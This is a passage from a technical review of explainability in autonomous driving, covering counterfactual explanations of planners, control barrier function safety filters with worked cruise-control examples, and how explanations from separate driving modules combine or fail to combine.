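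Completeness depends on what someone can predict from the scores. Since the scores record only outcomes, very different drives can get the same ones. One car might stay 2 seconds from a collision the whole time. Another might spend half the stretch at 3.5 seconds and the other half at 0.5. Both average 2 seconds, so they get identical scores if they finish with the same lead. An investigator would want to know that the second car came close to crashing, but the scores don't show it.

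The term "aggressiveness" is also misleading, because a car that pulls ahead by taking a better line through a corner scores as aggressive even though it puts no one at risk. Since the payoff of the race is the winner's final lead, saying that a car became more aggressive and won is close to saying that it got ahead and won. The regret-based car wins all four example races in the paper, and no one tested whether readers could predict its path from its scores.

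The software already has the data for a much more complete account. Each point rests on the eight numbers of a policy, and those rest on the weighted costs of every candidate trajectory. If the software logged the points, the policy numbers and the costs, a spectator could read the scores and an engineer could check the sums, which is close to the range of descriptions that Gilpin and colleagues recommend. The log would explain everything except the network's choice of action.

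### From the race track to the road

In racing, a crash that ends the race early gives both cars a payoff of zero, while the loser of a completed race gets a negative payoff. A car about to lose by 5 meters therefore gets a better payoff by crashing, which would be alarming on a street. The motion planner's own collision cost works against this, but a road version would need a different payoff from the start. Drivers who merge or meet on a narrow street mostly want the same thing, to get through unharmed, so one driver's gain is usually not the other's loss.

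Traffic also involves more than two road users. In the training games, each car had 64 possible sequences of three actions, which made 4,096 combinations for two cars. With five road users, there would be more than a billion. The explanation can also become outdated between decision points. At 10 meters per second, a car covers 80 meters in one 8-second stretch, and a cyclist can turn into its lane 30 meters ahead. The underlying planner would still react, but the explanation would not change until the next decision point.

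Describing a policy by its style carries over more easily. *PlannerForge* already gives FrenetiX presets such as Comfort, Sporty and Safety, and Safety sets the weights for obstacles and predictions to their maximum. Passengers can understand a preset's name without seeing 13 weights. To make the names informative, a manufacturer could measure what each preset does, for example how much room the car leaves when it passes a cyclist.

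### Answers from the planner's own search

Some planners choose a maneuver by simulating what would follow. Monte Carlo tree search, the most common method of this kind, simulates sequences of actions, runs more simulations of the promising ones, and picks the action with the best results. Since these simulations include alternatives to the chosen maneuver, they can help explain why the car didn't do something else.

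*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents CEMA, a system built on this idea. When a passenger asks about a lane change, CEMA goes back to a moment before it and uses the planner to simulate 100 ways the situation could have continued. The car changes lanes in only some of these simulations. CEMA then looks for two kinds of reason.

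CEMA identifies the purpose of a maneuver by comparing average results in futures with and without it. If the car reached its goal after 20 seconds in the futures with a lane change and 26 in the others, saving time is a likely purpose. To find the outside cause, CEMA fits a simple statistical model that predicts the lane change from what the other vehicles did. In one test scenario, CEMA answered that the lane change would reduce the time to the goal. When asked why, it said that the vehicle ahead would be slower, and then that this vehicle would slow down and turn right.

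Unlike racing scores, these answers support predictions. In another scenario, CEMA's explanation was that the car would have slowed down and given way if a certain vehicle had not stopped. An engineer can check such a claim by running the planner on that case. In all four test scenarios, the causes CEMA identified agreed with explanations by the experts who had built the planner. In one scenario, CEMA still identified the main causes when the researchers raised the number of vehicles to 20. A group of 200 people rated its explanations about as highly as the best ones written by other people, but such ratings don't test accuracy.

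CEMA can't identify something as a cause if it never varies across the simulated futures. If a cyclist rides steadily in the right lane in all 100 futures, the statistical model has no future without the cyclist for comparison. CEMA's answers also depend on the planner's predictions. When asked whether failing to give way could have caused a collision, CEMA answered that no collision would have occurred. That was true in the simulations but might not have been true on a real street.

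*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that removes its predecessor's blind spot by letting a language model query the simulator. The model can add or remove a vehicle, force a maneuver at a given time, or look up what a vehicle did. It writes an explanation after up to ten rounds of queries. In one scenario, the car had changed lanes, but it stayed in its lane both when the simulator stopped another vehicle from merging and when it removed that vehicle. This is good evidence that the merging vehicle caused the lane change.

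Gyevnár and colleagues got mixed results when they tested five language models on ten driving scenarios. Another language model acted as the reader and predicted the car's next action. Without an explanation, the reader was right 53% of the time. Letting the models question the simulator raised the reader's accuracy from 59% to 73% with one model's explanations and from 27% to 64% with another's. Accuracy fell to between 45% and 55% with the other three. The margins of error were about 10 points either way, so the smaller changes may be noise. The researchers also reported the best explanation from each series of rounds. They picked it partly by comparing it with their own expert account, which a car on the road would not have.

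Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, give a language model the recorded search directly, including the number of simulations, the average result and the risk for each action. They tested this on a toy problem in which a character crosses slippery ice, and 15 of 21 answers mentioned all the evidence they should have. But an answer can mention evidence without reporting it consistently. The published sample answer puts the risk of moving down at 34.1% in one paragraph and 78.4% in the next.

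*Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements* (2025), which generates "why" and "why not" arguments for board games, reports that consistent, readable descriptions become harder to produce as programmers refine the search.

Lu and colleagues' system could easily mislead an investigator because it may add simulations to the search record when a user asks a question. Tree search runs few simulations of actions that look bad early, so the record may contain almost nothing about the action in question. The system then runs more simulations and answers from the enlarged record. Suppose a planner stopped simulating overtaking after 3 poor results, and 300 later simulations confirm that overtaking was a bad idea. The later simulations justify the decision, but the car acted on the first 3. An investigator would need the search record as it stood when the car acted, stored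 separately from anything added later.

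## How can a car explain its control commands?

After the planner chooses a maneuver, the control module turns the planned path into steering, throttle and brake commands many times a second. If a neural network computes these commands, an engineer sees only numbers, such as 0.8 on a throttle scale, without the reasons for them. Zheng and colleagues leave the network opaque and add a readable step after it. A safety filter checks each command and changes it if it would break a written rule, so the rule explains the change. Yang, Chen and colleagues built and tested the filters that this case study describes in *Differentiable Safe Controller Design through Control Barrier Functions* (2022).

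### A limit on how fast the margin may shrink

The rule comes from a control barrier function, a formula *h*(*x*) that measures the safety margin in state *x*, which includes quantities such as speed and distance. The safe set contains every state with *h*(*x*) ≥ 0. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), an overview of the theory, covers cars and robots that walk on stepping stones.

A filter can change only the command *u*, so it needs a condition on *u* that keeps the car inside the safe set. Engineers write the car's motion as *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*, where *f* is what would happen with a command of zero and *g* is the effect of the command. The condition is:

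*L*_f *h*(*x*) + *L*_g *h*(*x*) · *u* + *α*(*h*(*x*)) ≥ 0

The first two terms, one from *f* and one from the command, add up to the rate at which the margin changes. The function *α* increases with the margin and equals zero when the margin is zero. A large margin may therefore shrink quickly, a small one only slowly, and a margin of zero not at all. With *α*(*h*) = *h*, a margin of 2 meters cannot fall below 0.74 meters within a second, and it never reaches zero.

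The filter then looks for the allowed command closest to the network's command *k*(*x*):

minimize ‖*u* − *k*(*x*)‖², subject to the condition above and the car's physical limits

This is a quadratic program, a type of problem that a computer can solve quickly. If the network's command already meets the condition, the filter does not change it. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) reports that most existing filters have this all-or-nothing logic, which makes them easy to describe.

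### A worked example: following a slower car

In Yang's cruise-control test, the car should drive at 30 meters per second, but the car ahead travels at a constant 16. The barrier function is

*h* = gap − 1.8 × speed

so the gap must be at least the distance the car covers in 1.8 seconds. The command runs from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full throttle). In the model, speed changes at a rate of 2.5*u* − 0.1 × speed, and the gap changes at a rate of 16 − speed. The published equation leaves out the 16, as if the car ahead were parked. This must be a slip, because Yang and colleagues expect their car to settle at 16 meters per second.

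The margin therefore changes at a rate of

(16 − speed) − 1.8 × (2.5*u* − 0.1 × speed) = 16 − 0.82 × speed − 4.5*u*

Taking *α*(*h*) = *h* for illustration, the condition becomes:

*u* ≤ (16 + gap − 2.62 × speed) / 4.5

At 20 meters per second with a gap of 38 meters, the margin is 2 meters and the command may not exceed about 0.36. Without the correction for the lead car's speed, the limit would be −3.2, which is beyond full braking and would rule out every command.

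Suppose the network outputs 0.8. In this model, that command would hold the speed at 20 meters per second, and the margin would shrink at 4 meters per second, twice as fast as the condition allows. The filter therefore replaces 0.8 with 0.36, and the car slows down at about 1.1 meters per second squared.

This correction is easy to explain at more than one level of detail. A passenger could read that the car slowed down because it was getting too close to the car ahead. An engineer could see the original command, the limit and the formula, and work out the limit for any other speed and gap. Both explanations are faithful because the filter's calculation determined the command.

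The explanation should also include the choice of *α*. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes *α* as a setting that ranges from permissive to intervening early. With *α*(*h*) = 2*h*, the limit in the example would be exactly 0.8 and the filter would not change the command. With *α*(*h*) = *h*/2, the limit would be 0.13. A command that the filter classes as unsafe would therefore shrink the margin faster than an engineer chose to allow, but would not necessarily cause a crash.

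A larger gap is that the filter gives no reason for commands it leaves unchanged. If the network outputs 0.1, the filter passes it on, and nobody learns why the network produced 0.1 instead of 0.3. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) measured how often filters intervene when people drive in a racing simulator. Even in racing, most inputs went through unchanged. A filter that moved the driver's input to the nearest allowed one was active 30.3% of the time, and a filter that took over completely at the last moment was active 19.7% of the time.

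The filter is therefore much better for explaining what the car will not do. "It keeps at least 1.8 seconds behind the car ahead" is short enough for any passenger to understand, and it is true whenever the filter's assumptions hold. Few other descriptions of a neural network's driving are as easy to read and accurate in as many situations.

### Training the network with its filter

The nearest allowed command may be a poor choice in the long run, because the filter accounts only for the present moment. For example, braking harder now might avoid a long series of small corrections. A network trained without the filter cannot learn to allow for this, because a filter added afterward plays no part in the training calculation. Training estimates how a small change to each of the network's parameters would affect the loss over the drive, then adjusts the parameters to reduce it.

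Yang and colleagues therefore put the filter inside the network as its last layer. Their differentiable filter solves the same quadratic program, but the training software can also calculate how the solution changes with the filter's input. The network is then trained on the loss of the corrected command. The formula and the limit stay the same, so an output of 0.8 still becomes 0.36.

The gauge map, their other trainable filter, doesn't look for the nearest allowed command. It shrinks the whole range of possible outputs to fit inside the safe range and keeps the proportions. For a network output *v* and a safe set *Q* that has zero in its interior, the formula is:

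*G*(*v* | *Q*) = (‖*v*‖∞ / *γ*_Q(*v*)) · *v*

Here ‖*v*‖∞ is the largest absolute value in *v*, and *γ*_Q(*v*) is the factor by which *Q* must be scaled to put *v* on its edge. An output halfway to the edge of its range is mapped halfway to the edge of the safe set, in the same direction. Since zero may not be a safe command, the software first shifts the safe set so that a point well inside it sits at zero. For this point, Yang and colleagues use the center of the largest ball that fits inside the set.

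With a single command, that center is the middle of the safe interval. In the example, the interval runs from −1 to 0.36, so its middle is −0.32 and its half-width is 0.68. The final command is −0.32 + 0.68 × the network's output, so an output of 0.8 becomes a command of 0.22.

| Network output | After the nearest-point filter | After the gauge map |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | −0.12 |
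| −0.5 | −0.50 | −0.66 |

The last two outputs were already safe, but the gauge map changes them anyway. With an output of 0.3, the car slows down at 2.3 meters per second squared instead of 1.25. So "It steps in only when needed" correctly describes the nearest-point filter but not the gauge map. At this speed, the gauge map leaves the output unchanged only when the gap is at least 41 meters, which makes the whole range from −1 to 1 safe.

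Zheng and colleagues say that people can understand the gauge map too. That is reasonable for a single command, since an engineer can read 0.8 as "80% of the way from the middle of the safe range to the top". But with the map, the network's output is not itself a command, so the reader needs to know both ends of the safe range to predict what the car will do, even when the car is in no danger.

*Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Walter, Markgraf and colleagues, 2025) compares the nearest-point filter with a proportional map much like this one and finds the same difference. It also explains that the proportional map has an advantage in training because it keeps different outputs different. The nearest-point filter changes both 0.8 and 0.81 to 0.36, so the training software has no information about which way to adjust the network. To restore that information,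 Walter and colleagues add a penalty for the distance between the network's output and the corrected command.

Such a penalty also matters for explanations. Without it, training does not favor an output just above the limit over one far above it, so a large correction in the log may not mean that the network came close to causing an accident.

Walter and colleagues also propose a compromise, a curved map that changes safe commands less. In the cruise-control example, their formula turns 0.8 into about 0.33 and 0.3 into about 0.19. Safe commands still change, and few passengers could follow a formula with hyperbolic tangents. Their tests involved a pendulum, a quadrotor and a household energy system, but no cars.

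### Did training improve completeness?

The evidence that Zheng and colleagues offer for high completeness is task performance comparable to that of model predictive control, a method that plans several steps ahead with a model of the car and repeats the calculation as it drives. Yang's cost for the cruise-control test adds up

0.01 × (speed − 30)² + 0.05*u*²

over 20 seconds, so it penalizes driving below the desired speed and using strong commands. Yang and colleagues also tested the filters on two simulated aircraft that had to avoid each other. The table gives average costs from five random starts per test, and lower is better.

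| Method | Safe? | Cruise control | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive control | Yes | 269.3 | 1,346.8 |
| Network without a filter | No | 640.3 | 712.0 |
| Network with a filter added afterward | Yes | 818.2 | 2,557.6 |
| Differentiable filter | Yes | 258.3 | 1,900.7 |
| Gauge map | Yes | 270.9 | 2,157.8 |
| Middle of the safe range, no learning | Yes | 734.8 | 3,495.9 |

In the cruise-control test, both trainable filters matched predictive control and needed less computing time, with 0.35 seconds for the differentiable filter and 0.28 for the gauge map, against 3.11 for predictive control. But Zheng and colleagues do not mention the aircraft test, where the differentiable filter's cost was 41% higher than predictive control's and the gauge map's was 60% higher.

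The cruise-control result for the filter added afterward also needs some care, because the unfiltered network was already poor. It broke the gap rule and still had more than twice the cost of predictive control. With the filter, it did worse than always choosing the middle of the safe range, which involves no learning. A better network might have lost much less when engineers added a filter. The aircraft test supports Yang's conclusion more convincingly, because there the filtered network beat the middle of the safe range and the trainable filters still did better.

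The reported costs are larger than the published formula allows. At speeds between 0 and 30 meters per second, 20 seconds of driving cannot cost more than about 181. Yang and colleagues probably added up the values at steps of a tenth of a second without multiplying by the length of the step. This would not change the ranking, but it would mean that the car with the filter added afterward typically drove at around 10 meters per second, about 20 below the desired speed and well below the speed of the car ahead. With the differentiable filter, the shortfall would have been about 11 meters per second.

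The differentiable filter has the same description as the filter added after training, so training with it improved the driving without changing how complete the description is. The gauge map needs a slightly longer description because the reader has to know the middle and width of the safe range.

Zheng complains that the standard filter's long-term effects are hard to predict. This concerns completeness in Gilpin's sense, because the formula gives the next command but not the car's speed 20 seconds later. Training could help if it taught the network to produce fewer unsafe commands, since the car would then follow the network's own output more often. Yang and colleagues report costs and computing times, but not how often each filter changed a command.

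Zheng and colleagues also suggest a more flexible gauge map that would not have to keep the proportions. They expect it to be somewhat less interpretable but more complete. The gain in completeness would again be in the driving, because a less constrained map would allow more options for a safe command.

### What the guarantee assumes

The car is guaranteed to stay 1.8 seconds behind only if *h* is a valid barrier function, meaning that in every relevant state, some allowed command satisfies the condition. *Activated Backstepping with Control Barrier Functions* (2025), a paper on automated vehicles, says the success of the approach depends on this. Such a function is difficult to find, and Yang and colleagues assume they have one.

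Yang and colleagues' own example doesn't quite meet the requirement. The margin must not shrink when it is zero, but under full braking it changes at a rate of 20.5 − 0.82 × speed, which is negative above 25 meters per second. A car traveling at 30 meters per second exactly 54 meters behind the car ahead therefore has no allowed command. Braking fully would still prevent a collision, but the gap would briefly be about 2 meters too short. The run that Yang and colleagues plot starts at 30 meters per second with a gap of 100 meters. Its initial margin of 46 meters gives the car time to slow down before the margin reaches zero.

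The filter also needs an accurate model of how the car and its surroundings move. If the car ahead in the example slowed to 10 meters per second, the limit would drop from 0.36 to −0.98, almost full braking. A filter that still used 16 meters per second would keep allowing 0.36, and its log would record the command as within the limit.

Borquez and Fisac (2026), in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, tested what happens when the model is wrong. They simulated a small racing car and ran 60 laps with each filter. With the friction the filters assumed, no filtered car crashed, while the same network without a filter crashed on 45 laps. They then lowered the friction from 1.05 to 0.6 without updating the filters. A permissive filter, which let the margin shrink by up to 55% per step, crashed on 10 laps, while a cautious one with a limit of 8% completed all 60.

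On the slippery track, the filters were as readable as on the normal one, but their guarantee no longer held. An explanation of a filtered command should therefore list the conditions the filter assumes, including friction, so that an investigator can compare them with the road conditions at the time.

The last assumption is that the filter receives the correct speed and gap. If perception reported a gap of 41 meters instead of 38, the limit in the cruise-control example would rise to just above 1. The filter would then pass any command, and the record would still show it working as designed.

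### Filters with learned parts

In Yang's design, the network is opaque and the rule is fixed. Many other researchers let a network adjust the rule too, because a fixed rule can make a car needlessly cautious. Xiao, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *BarrierNet*, took this approach a year earlier. They multiply *α* by a positive number *p* that a neural network chooses afresh in each situation. For a car merging into traffic under the same 1.8-second rule, with *u* now standing for acceleration, the condition is:

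1.8*u* ≤ (speed of the car ahead − own speed) + *p* × (gap − 1.8 × own speed)

In Yang's example, a car travels at 20 meters per second, 38 meters behind another doing 16 (the published version swaps the two speeds). With *p* = 1, the car must slow down at 1.1 meters per second squared or more, while with *p* = 2 it may hold its speed. An engineer can read *p* in the log and check the arithmetic, but the reason for its value is hidden inside the network.

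Xiao and colleagues call their layer interpretable. That description fits the guarantee that the car will never break the gap rule, because the guarantee holds for any positive *p* that varies smoothly enough. It fits the limit itself less well, because a BarrierNet user would have to predict a network's output to predict the limit. In Yang's design, anyone with the formula can predict the limit from the speed and the gap alone.

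The safety guarantee did not always hold in the experiments. Ten BarrierNets trained on a controller that drove right at the 1.8-second boundary sometimes fell slightly below it. The proof assumes continuous time, but the software updates the command in steps, so the car can cross the boundary between updates. When the training examples stayed away from the boundary, all ten models kept to the rule. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that engineers have to set the number of safety rules before training, although the number of nearby vehicles changes constantly.

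BarrierNet needs the car's state, which is hard to get from a camera. In *Differentiable Control Barrier Functions for Vision-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained particular parts of their network to output the positions of the car and of obstacles, and deeper parts to output speed and steering angle, all of which the final BarrierNet layer uses. They tested the system on a full-size car with virtual obstacles and real parked vehicles. This design makes the network easier to explain because an engineer can compare each estimate with a measurement on the road. However, the safety guarantee applies to the estimated positions, so it depends on their accuracy.

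*ABNet* (2024), a later member of the family, combines several BarrierNets. In one version, each focuses on a different part of the image, such as the left or right lane boundary. In its simulated driving tests, the older BarrierNet models had learned to slow down markedly, while the ABNet models learned to steer correctly. All of them apply barrier conditions to the commands, so knowing that a model uses such a condition is little help in predicting how the car will get past an obstacle.

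In *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*, Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) also train a network to adjust *α*, but they avoid solving a quadratic program while the car drives. Their software calculates a short list of candidate corrections and picks the closest allowed one. It leaves outputs that are already safe unchanged, so unlike the gauge map, it can still be described simply as stepping in only when needed. The learned *α* still affects when a correction is needed, and the proof again assumes a valid barrier function.

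In the filter that Oh and colleagues tested, a network replaces the barrier function. The network learns from millions of simulated steps how safe each state is and how safe each command would leave the car, so the filter needs no equations of motion. The filter then picks the command closest to the driver's that would keep the car's estimated safety at or above a set fraction of its current value. This suits cars that are too complicated for a simple model. But it replaces a readable formula, gap − 1.8 × speed, with the output of a network that has 133 inputs, and Oh and colleagues did not verify that the learned function is a valid barrier.

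The simulator informed drivers of each correction with an arrow whose direction and length showed how the filter had changed the steering or pedals. An arrow accurately shows the size of a correction but not the reason for it. In the study, 83 people drove with this filter, with one that took over abruptly, or with none. The group with the abrupt filter gave significantly lower ratings for predictability than the unassisted group, although that filter showed the same kind of arrows. Oh and colleagues report no significant differences in how well the filters' actions made sense to people.

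Borquez and Fisac use a network's confidence to adjust the filter. A second network measures how unfamiliar the current lidar scans are, and the filter becomes more cautious as familiarity falls. On the slippery track, this version completed all 60 laps and was half a second per lap faster than the cautious filter. The system cannot detect friction, so it would be wrong to explain this result by saying that the car noticed the slippery surface and slowed down. It became cautious in sharp corners because they did not resemble its training tracks, and low friction happened to be dangerous in those corners. Borquez and Fisac point this out and call their results preliminary.

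*Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (2026) keeps the original driving network and adds a second one that corrects it during a hazard. A gate between the two networks responds to learned estimates of whether the car can stay safe or return to safety. In one scenario from real driving logs, the correction began as the estimates fell, and the original network took over again at 9.9 seconds. The gate's record would show an investigator when the correction was active, but not whether the estimates that opened the gate were right.

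## Do explanations of the parts add up to an explanation of the car?

Zheng and colleagues conclude that people need explainability "across the stack" before they can trust a car with decisions that affect their safety. But the group tested its localizer, racing planner and safety filters separately. Each explanation assumes that its module's input is correct, but in a real car that input would come from another module, which could be wrong.

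### A half-meter error

In an invented example, a car 1.9 meters wide is centered in a lane 3.5 meters wide, with 80 centimeters to spare on each side, on a road where traffic keeps to the right. A cyclist is riding near the right edge, so the planner moves the car 60 centimeters to the left to pass. That should leave 20 centimeters between the car and the left lane line. But the localization system's estimate of the car's position is half a meter too far to the right, so the car crosses the line by 30 centimeters.

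| Module | Explanation in the log | Actual situation |
|---|---|---|
| Localization | The car was in the center of its lane, with a typical error of 10 centimeters | It was 50 centimeters left of center |
| Planning | The car moved 60 centimeters left to give the cyclist room and stayed 20 centimeters inside its lane | It crossed the line by 30 centimeters |
| Control | The car followed the planned path to within 2 centimeters | It drove half a meter to the left of that path |

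The planner has the right distance to the cyclist because the sensors measure it directly from the car. But the lane boundary comes from the stored map, so its distance from the car depends on the pose. Control can't detect the mistake either, since it uses the same wrong pose to measure how well the car follows the path.

The explanations from planning and control are faithful because they report the numbers that determined the path and the steering. Yet anyone who reads all three explanations will conclude that the car stayed in its lane. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) calls a wrong action with a wrong explanation the most undesirable combination, because the explanation does not help engineers correct the fault.

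### How often all the explanations are right

Suppose localization, planning and control each come with an explanation that is right 95% of the time. If the three explanations are always wrong in the same situations, all three are right 95% of the time. If no two are ever wrong at once, one of them is wrong 5 + 5 + 5 = 15% of the time, so all three are right 85% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right 0.95³, or about 86%, of the time.

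Separate scores for each module can't show where in that range a car falls, so someone would have to check all three explanations on the same drives. The range also widens with more modules. With ten, all the explanations could be right at once anywhere from 50% to 95% of the time, or about 60% if the failures are independent.

Even these figures could be too high. A tester who only compares each explanation with its own module's calculations would mark the planning and control explanations as correct in the half-meter example.

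### What joining the modules would take

Zheng and colleagues want to quantify the uncertainty at each step, but this only helps if the next module uses it. In the example, the car crosses the line if it is more than 20 centimeters left of its estimated position. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 centimeters, the chance of this is about 2%. If localization had reported a standard deviation of 30 centimeters, the chance would have been 25%, and a planner that took this into account could have stayed behind the cyclist. It could also have given a good reason for staying back, that the car's position relative to the line was uncertain.

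The software would also have to combine uncertainties from different modules. If steering adds a typical error of 10 centimeters, independent of the pose error, the total is √(10² + 10²), or 14 centimeters, and the chance of crossing rises from 2% to 8%. If both errors have the same cause and push the car the same way, the total is 20 centimeters and the chance is 16%.

An investigator would also need a record of what each module received and sent. In *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing*, Wan, Huai and colleagues (2024) represent each run of a module as a pair of messages, one containing its inputs and the other its output. They report that driving software can generate more than 100 messages a second (over 6,000 a minute) and that a single planning message can contain over a thousand numbers, so they built a tool to search the messages.

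The tool reruns a driving violation in a simulator, which has the true position of every object. It replaces the output of every module except the planner with ideal output. If the violation still happens, the tool attributes it to the planner, whose output it can't replace because nobody has an ideal planner. Otherwise, it replaces the output of the other modules one at a time until the violation disappears. It then searches for the last message at which switching to correct output would still have prevented the violation. In tests with real bugs and inserted faults, the tool found the right module every time and the right message in more than 98% of cases.

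In the half-meter example, the tool would identify localization as the cause, because the car stays in its lane when the pose is correct. It would rule out the planner, although a planner that kept a wider margin could also have prevented the crossing. The published procedure also stops at the first module whose replacement prevents the violation. If a crash required two faults, the tool would report only the one it tested first. If either fault alone would have caused the crash, replacing one module at a time would not prevent it, and the tool would not identify any module.

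In *ROCAS*, Feng, Ye and colleagues (2024) also look for the object outside the car that triggered the accident. In one of their simulations, an open-source driving program stopped for no apparent reason in the middle of a roundabout. When they removed a red truck from the scene, the car kept going. They compare the messages from two such runs to find the first module that behaved differently, then search that module's settings. Here, the program braked whenever a network's estimate of the probability that it should brake exceeded 0.1. From the car's angle, the truck looked a little like a red light, which raised the estimate to around 0.2. Raising the threshold to 0.5 prevented the stop, but changing the maximum speed did not.

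This explanation connects the truck, the network's output and the braking rule, and an engineer can test it. But it doesn't prove that the threshold was wrong, because with a threshold of 0.5, the car might drive through a real red light that the network rated at 0.4.

### When joint training changes what a pose means

Some researchers join modules by training them together, which can make the messages between them harder to interpret. Jahncke and Betz (2025), in *MIND-Stack*, connected a localization network to a simple steering controller on a small racing car. The controller sets the steering angle *δ* with a readable formula:

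*δ* = *k*ₕ · *e*_head + arctan(*k*ₑ · *e*_cross / *v*)

Here *e*_head is the error in the car's heading, *e*_cross is its distance from the planned path, *v* is its speed, and the two *k* values are settings. With *k*ₑ set to 1.8, a half-meter error in the pose changes the steering by about 10 degrees at 5 meters per second.

Jahncke and Betz first trained the network to estimate the car's true pose, then trained it further to keep the car close to its path. The second stage can improve the driving by shifting the estimated pose, because a wrong estimate may produce better steering than a correct one. In five of the six test scenarios, their published settings for this stage include no penalty for a wrong pose.

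The retrained localizer still outputs a position on a map, but that may no longer be the car's position. Jahncke and Betz therefore run an unaltered copy alongside it so that people can compare the two. They say their stack remains as interpretable as traditional rule-based software. This is true of the steering formula, but it is true of the pose only if the reader also has the unaltered copy's output.

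### Gilpin's subsystems that check each other

Gilpin's doctoral thesis, *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations* (2020), proposes a way to reconcile modules whose outputs conflict. It divides a simplified car into vision, lidar and "tactics", which covers braking, steering and power. Each subsystem has a monitor that translates its output into simple statements and checks them against common-sense rules. All the monitors use the same vocabulary, so another program, the explanation synthesizer, can compare their reasons and give less weight to a subsystem whose output makes no sense.

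The synthesizer follows a list of priorities: passenger safety, how safe passengers feel, their comfort, and efficiency. Gilpin implemented only the first, as a rule that passengers are safe if the car keeps a steady speed and direction and no large, moving object is nearby. The list doesn't mention people outside the car, although the condition about large objects protects some of them too.

Gilpin tested the design on a simulation of the March 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. The car's software had classified her as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle. In the simulation, the vision monitor found these labels inconsistent, the lidar monitor reported a large moving object to avoid, and the tactics monitor recommended driving on. The synthesizer relied on lidar and recommended that the car veer and slow down. But the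 simulator couldn't show someone walking with a bicycle, so Gilpin adjusted the lidar data by hand and supplied the changing labels. The test shows that the rules can resolve this conflict, but not that they would have worked on the real car's data.

A second test used 18,538 labeled objects from real drives. Gilpin gave some of them wrong labels or slightly wrong sizes and measured how often the system could tell these errors from normal data.

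| Method | Correct | False alarms | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report every subsystem's errors | 85.6% | 7.1% | 7.3% |
| Always prefer one subsystem | 88.9% | 7.9% | 3.2% |
| Use the safety priority | 93.5% | 4.8% | 1.7% |

Reconciling the subsystems reduced missed errors by about three-quarters. However, the system can detect an error and still give unsafe advice. In one example, Gilpin relabeled a pedestrian as a traffic cone. The system correctly flagged the cone as too tall, but its explanation ended with "Ignoring objects detected to the right". Only the label was wrong, so a car that followed this advice could hit the pedestrian. The advice also conflicts with Gilpin's own principle that the car should discount a faulty subsystem without disregarding it completely.

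*Explaining Multimodal Errors in Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), a later paper on the same design, calls the monitors' statements a "debugging language". This language helps only when the subsystems describe the same thing. Without that overlap, Gilpin notes, the synthesizer can only summarize. In the half-meter example, the modules report a pose, a path and a tracking error, which do not contradict each other. A camera that measured the distance to the painted line would provide the overlap, because it would show the line half a meter from where the map and pose place it.

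*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) provides some evidence that monitors work better with this kind of context. Its monitor uses a language model to check whether a driving network's written reasoning matches its path. When given only the raw points of the path, the monitor often confused bends in the road with sideways maneuvers. With the best language model, adding the car's position relative to the lane raised the monitor's F1 score from 0.61 to 0.82, where a higher score means fewer false alarms and missed cases overall. But if those lane positions came from a map and a wrong pose, they would be wrong too.

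### A framework for the whole stack

Kuznietsov and colleagues reviewed the field partly to find out how researchers combine explanations across a car. In September 2023, they searched three databases for papers on explainable driving that mentioned safety or trust in the title, abstract or keywords. After removing duplicates, they had 256 papers on methods and 17 on general frameworks, and they selected 84 publications in total. They sorted the methods into five groups:

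- Models that are interpretable by design.
- Proxy models.
- Interpretable monitors that check another system's output.
- Additional outputs, such as heat maps, that a system produces while it works.
- Interpretable ways to generate difficult test situations before a car goes on the road.

They found many methods for perception and planning but listed only two for control, one of them the safety filters from Zheng and colleagues. They found only three relevant frameworks, and none showed in detail how to combine specific methods across the modules.

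They therefore propose their own framework, SafeX. A central monitoring system checks each module's output and collects information from the modules to answer users' questions. One version keeps neural networks in every module and adds heat maps, proxy models and monitors. For example, a decision tree checks the planner, and CEMA explains the car's maneuvers by simulating alternatives. The other version uses interpretable modules throughout, including a planner based on tree search and Zheng's safety filters.

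SafeX is a proposed design, and the review reports no tests of it. It is more specific than the earlier frameworks about which methods to use, but it leaves out how the central monitor should resolve a disagreement, the problem Gilpin worked on.

Kuznietsov and colleagues recommend several independent layers of monitoring, so that one layer can catch what another misses. Three monitors that each miss 10% of faults would together miss only 0.1% if their misses were independent, but still 10% if they always missed the same faults. In the half-meter example, monitors for planning and control would not be independent, because both would rely on the same wrong pose.

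Researchers still often work on one module at a time. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi and Trapp, 2025) presents a readable monitor that explains how driving conditions affect the reliability of perception. A planner could use the monitor's warnings to drive more cautiously, but someone would have to design and test that connection.

### Is a modular car explainable by construction?

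Supporters of modular design can point out that engineers can see the messages between modules, test each module separately, and replace one without rebuilding the others. Kuznietsov and colleagues say that errors are easier to trace in modular systems than in a single network. Wan's tool depends on this structure because it replaces the modules' separate outputs.

One objection is the number of possible configurations. Feng and colleagues report that Apollo, Baidu's driving software, has more than 1,100 settings. If each could take only two values, there would be over 10³³⁰ combinations, so no one could check them all, even if each module is easy to read.

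A further difficulty is that the modules affect one another. Wan and colleagues point out that a collision with the car ahead could happen because perception missed that car, prediction didn't anticipate its braking, the planner responded badly or control braked too late. Some errors have no effect, because object tracking, for example, can compensate when a detector briefly misses a car. There is also feedback, since every movement changes what the sensors read next, and two runs of the same scenario don't produce exactly the same messages. Wan and colleagues therefore match messages from different runs by the car's position, speed and acceleration.

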